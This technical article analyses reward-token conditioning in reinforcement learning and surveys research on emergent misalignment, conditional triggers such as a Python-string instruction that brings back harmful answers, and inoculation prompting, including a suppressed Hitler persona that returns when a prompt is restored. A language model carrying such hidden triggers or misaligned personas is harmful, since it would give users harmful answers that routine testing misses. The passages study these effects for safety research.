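Given the low token, the model still imitates the drives that missed the train. But by the last row, nearly all of those drives took the back street and missed the train through bad luck, so a model that imitates them has a good chance of catching it.

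Fine-tuning only on good trajectories does no harm to a firm that only wants to catch trains, but a game designer who wants an opponent with adjustable skill can no longer adjust it. Keeping poorer trajectories in the data, as Quark and RECAP do, avoids this problem.

### Starting from poor data

A high target helps little if nothing in the data suggests how to reach it. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) gives an example in which the agent picks one number between −1 and 1. The reward is highest, at 1, when the agent picks 0, and falls to 0 at one end of the range and −1 at the other.

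If the data contain only picks near the two ends, no example pairs a reward of 1 with a pick near 0, so a model conditioned on a reward of 1 must extrapolate. If its picks land near the ends again, relabelling them only adds more low-reward examples.

Return conditioning teaches a model how its action should change with the requested return. Improving on poor data requires an estimate of how a slight change in the action would affect the return. A value network can provide this estimate, so Yan and colleagues add one, trained with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method. The model's loss then has the same form as QT's, with a TD3 term, weighted by 0.1, that pushes towards actions with high estimated values. The table shows average scores after fine-tuning on data from four simulated robots.

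| Data before fine-tuning | Online Decision Transformer | TD3 term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 datasets | 55.1 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| The four recorded from random actions | 17.6 | 69.4 | 66.3 |

Imitating the relabelled attempts barely improved results on these robots once the TD3 term was present, but it helped more on harder tasks. With a simulated hand, fine-tuning on the TD3 term alone often failed, and combining the two worked best in the small and medium ant mazes. Raising the target gradually did not solve the original method's problem.

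In QT, this kind of push made the model respond less to the target return. Yan and colleagues scored their models at an expert-level target, so their main results can't show whether a lower target still produces a lower return.

Yan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to avoid extreme targets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' limit on the shortfall caused by luck depends on return coverage, which shrinks as the target moves above the data. Yan and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the limit then grows faster than the target. This allows for a large shortfall but doesn't prove that the achieved return must fall, as they conclude. Experiments also suggest caution. According to *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024), Online Decision Transformer did badly on a set of control tasks when it started without a log, and overshooting the target was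 sometimes catastrophic.

### Relabelling random outcomes

Relabelling can also make a good policy worse. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves this with an example that amounts to a machine with two buttons and two lamps. Button A lights the red lamp 60% of the time and the green one otherwise, and button B does the reverse. Users ask for each colour equally often.

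The best policy presses A for red and B for green, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose a model already does this and makes 1,000 attempts. The 500 requests for red produce 300 red lamps and 200 green ones, and the 500 requests for green produce 300 green and 200 red. After relabelling, the data contain 500 examples of lighting the red lamp, of which 300 used A and 200 used B. The retrained model therefore presses A for red only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to

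$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

Further rounds leave the rate at 0.52, however much data they use, compared with 0.50 for pressing at random. When an attempt at red produces green, relabelling turns it into a demonstration of how to get green, even though it used the button less likely to produce green.

The problem needs both chance and a mixture of requests. The taxi firm avoids it by always asking for success. The damage also depends on how much chance there is:

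| How often a button lights its own lamp | Best possible success rate | After relabelling and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the pattern in the last row is general. If an environment is close enough to deterministic, the success rate stays close to the best possible after any fixed number of rounds. They prove the same for the limit of endless rounds only under extra conditions, such as a unique best policy, or for a version that mixes a little randomness into each new policy. That version resembles Online Decision Transformer, which also enforces randomness.

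In some environments that are further from deterministic, an arbitrarily small change in the odds can make the success rate jump. The theory also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and it leaves out the store of old trajectories, so it describes an idealized version of the methods people use.

### Mixing reward tokens into GRPO

Reinforcement learning can use reward tokens without relabelling anything. RC-GRPO, the method of Zhong and colleagues, does this with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt $j$ gets an advantage

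$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_j$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches nothing. Zhong and colleagues argue that this happens often to a model trained only on perfect demonstrations, because it does nearly the same thing every time.

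Training uses reward tokens to make the model's attempts at the same task differ. In the first stage, the model trains on 90% of a set of 800 expert trajectories with a high-reward token and 800 failures with a low-reward token. The remaining 10% of each kind is held back for testing. In the second stage, GRPO samples five attempts per task and gives each one a high or low token at random, with equal chances. At test time, the user always supplies the high token.

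The tasks come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model issues a series of software commands to manage files, post messages or handle support tickets. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B and tested them on 80 tasks. The table gives the success rate, with the number of tasks solved in brackets.

| First stage | Second stage | Qwen | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
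| Expert trajectories only | GRPO | 48.75% (39) | 35.00% (28) |
| Expert trajectories only | GRPO with tokens | 46.25% (37) | 35.00% (28) |
| Both kinds, with tokens | GRPO | 73.75% (59) | 46.25% (37) |
| Both kinds, with tokens | GRPO with tokens | 85.00% (68) | 48.75% (39) |

Before any of this training, Qwen solved 11.25% of the tasks and LLaMA none.

Most of the improvement comes from the first stage. Learning from both kinds of trajectory in that stage, followed by ordinary GRPO, added 20 tasks for Qwen and nine for LLaMA. Using tokens in GRPO added nine more for Qwen and two for LLaMA, but none when the first stage hadn't taught the model the tokens. A simple test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives Qwen's nine-task gain a z-score of about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. LLaMA's two-task gain could easily be chance.

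Other differences in training may explain part of the gains. In the listed settings, the first stage makes five passes over 1,440 examples when it uses both kinds of trajectory, but two passes over 720 when it uses only expert trajectories. The batch size is 256 for GRPO with tokens and 64 for ordinary GRPO. Zhong and colleagues also describe ordinary GRPO as sampling attempts without a token, which would be unfamiliar input for a model that had seen a token in every first-stage example.

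The split between training and test tasks is unclear too. The benchmark has four versions of its tasks, and Zhong and colleagues say they kept all versions of a task on the same side of the split. Each version should then have the same number of test tasks, but they list 18, 23, 17 and 22. If those numbers are right, at least six of the 23 test tasks in the long-context version must have had another version in the training set. This would inflate every row of the table, and might favour whichever model trained longest.

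### What the high token learned

The expert trajectories came from the benchmark's answer files, while the failures came from Qwen's own attempts. The model could therefore have learned to associate the high-reward token with the answer key's style as well as with success. Confounding source with quality in this way would matter for the claim that the token controls quality, though it may not matter for raising the score, since the answer key is worth copying.

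Zhong and colleagues report success rates under the high token but not the low token, so it is unknown how much of Qwen's 85% success rate depends on the token.

### One update under two tokens

There is reason to suspect that the second stage narrows the gap. Suppose a group of five attempts has a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49.

| Attempt | Token | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
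| 1 | High | 1 | +0.82 |
| 2 | High | 1 | +0.82 |
| 3 | High | 0 | −1.22 |
| 4 | Low | 1 | +0.82 |
| 5 | Low | 0 | −1.22 |

The fourth attempt succeeded under the low token, and the update makes that success more likely under that token. The fifth attempt failed, as the first stage had taught the model to do, and the update makes that failure less likely. Training thus teaches the model to succeed under both tokens. GRPO leaves the low token on the fourth attempt, whereas Online Decision Transformer would have relabelled the attempt as high.

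A penalty for drifting from the first-stage model counteracts this, but its weight of 0.1 is small next to a reward of 1. With the textbook objective of reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, training to completion would multiply the odds of success by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, under either token. A success rate of 10% under the low token would rise to above 99.9%.

Real training may stop well short of that. Zhong and colleagues report a KL divergence of only 0.001 late in training, which suggests the model had changed little. But if that figure is an average per token, it could add up to a substantial change over a long sequence.

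If the gap does close, RC-GRPO loses the thing it was designed to supply. Zhong and colleagues prove that mixing the tokens guarantees an average variance within each group of at least

$$\frac{G-1}{G} \times p(1-p) \times \text{gap}^2$$

where $G$ is the group size and $p$ is the share of attempts with the high token. With a $G$ of 5 and a $p$ of 0.5, this is 0.2 times the square of the gap. A gap of 0.6 guarantees a variance of 0.072, and a gap of 0.1 guarantees only 0.002. Ordinary differences between attempts can still supply more.

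Mixing high and low reward tokens within a group can make its outcomes more varied at first. If a model succeeds on an easy task 98% of the time under the high token, all five attempts will succeed in 90% of groups. If it succeeds 38% of the time under the low token, mixing the two reduces the share of groups with identical outcomes to about 15%.

But varied attempts don't always provide useful information. If every high-token attempt succeeded and every low-token attempt failed, the groups would have plenty of variance, but no attempt would show a better way to act under either token. Training would mostly reinforce whatever the high-token attempts happened to do. The useful comparisons are between attempts with the same token, and on an easy task the model would learn from many of those to succeed under the low token, which no user plans to request. Those low-token comparisons could improve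 behavior under the high token only through the weights that the two tokens share.

The training logs are not enough to establish how the method works. Zhong and colleagues measure diversity as the difference between the highest and lowest advantage in a group, and report 3.58 for the full method late in training. With rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of five, their formula gives at most 2.5, so the logged figure must measure something else or come from different settings.

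The erosion of the low token is therefore an inference from the update rule. To test it, a builder could save copies of the model throughout the second stage and run each on the same tasks under both tokens. If the success rate rose under the low token but stayed steady under the high token, the low token would be losing its meaning while the model kept its skill. If the gap between the two rates held, the penalty would have been strong enough to prevent the erosion. Mixing labelled examples from the first stage into the second should slow any erosion.

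### Later training that never uses the label

Developers often follow labelled training with ordinary fine-tuning without the label. This does not directly train the model's response to the label, but it changes weights on which that response depends. Even so, Maini and colleagues' harmfulness tag was still useful after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

Other evidence comes from labels that nobody intended. A language model fine-tuned on examples of one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They tested it on general questions, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

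After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no harmful answers to the plain questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. A weak link between code and bad behaviour remained after long training without it.

The link was much stronger when the two kinds of data were mixed from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the examples, the model gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction and less than 0.4% of the time without it. The format had accidentally become a working low-reward token, and a developer who tested only questions without the instruction would have missed it.

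### Whether naming bad behaviour confines it

Some developers now deliberately train models to associate an unwanted behaviour with a prompt. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds a system prompt to the training examples that contain the behaviour, instructing the model to produce it, and removes the prompt after training. The prompt works like a low-reward token written in plain words, but its purpose is to keep the model from showing the behaviour when the prompt is absent.

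In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When every training example included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. It used capitals less than a model trained without the prompt, so the prompt had partly suppressed that habit too. In another test, training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code, but the models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset.

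Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the bad examples less surprising. If the prompt already makes Spanish responses likely, training pushes the model less toward speaking Spanish everywhere.

If this explanation is right, the model must already understand the label. A meaningless string did not confine the effects of insecure code, and neither did a prompt that mentioned coding but not the flaws. A name could work once the model had learned a meaning for it. After the team taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the plain instruction. Teaching it a similar fact about "Alice" and capitals had a weaker effect.

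A new reward token means nothing to the model at first. The model can learn the token's meaning from the contrast between high-reward and low-reward examples, but not if every example in the dataset carries the same new token. A developer who wants to inoculate with a new low-reward token would probably have to teach the model what it means first.

Before training, developers can check how strongly a prompt brings out the bad behaviour. A parallel paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025), found that prompts which bring it out more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. The check can also reveal prompts that don't bring out the behaviour at all. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this often happened with harmful behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a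 villainous and wicked advisor".

### How the confined behaviour gets out

A behaviour confined to one prompt is still in the model and can return when that prompt is restored. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" on a small set of answers matching Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. They then asked the model its name, using the same answer format as the biographical examples.

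Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, except in one failed training run out of ten, which the team excluded. They did so nearly every time when the team restored the inoculation prompt, so inoculation had both confined the behaviour to that prompt and strengthened it.

The persona was also only loosely confined to the inoculation prompt. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back at a substantial rate, even though it tells the model to do the opposite. Results varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona appeared only when the test prompt was very close to that prompt.

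Training a model on its own answers may limit how far the trained behavior spreads to other questions and prompts. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on another model's wrong answers gave harmful answers to general questions 21.6% of the time under the restored prompt. When it was trained on its own wrong answers, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning no longer triggered harmful answers. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

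Which prompts act like a given label seems to depend on how the model represents them internally. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity under different prompts. Prompts that produced activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt brought back more of the suppressed behaviour, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording.

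A dedicated token for the label does not by itself solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a new token meaning roughly "quarantine" in its inoculation prompts. Every tested prompt containing the token increased misbehaviour. Prompts that negated the instruction often did too, as did some English synonyms for the token. The model's misbehaviour depended more on the token than on the meaning of the sentence around it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that more selective inoculation narrows the set of triggers.

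A more direct remedy is to train the model to ignore the label. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests this by restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to answer as it would without the prompt. If the training fully succeeds, the prompt no longer affects the model's answers. That suits a developer who used the label only to keep bad behaviour out of the finished model, but it would defeat the purpose of a reward token that users are meant to switch.
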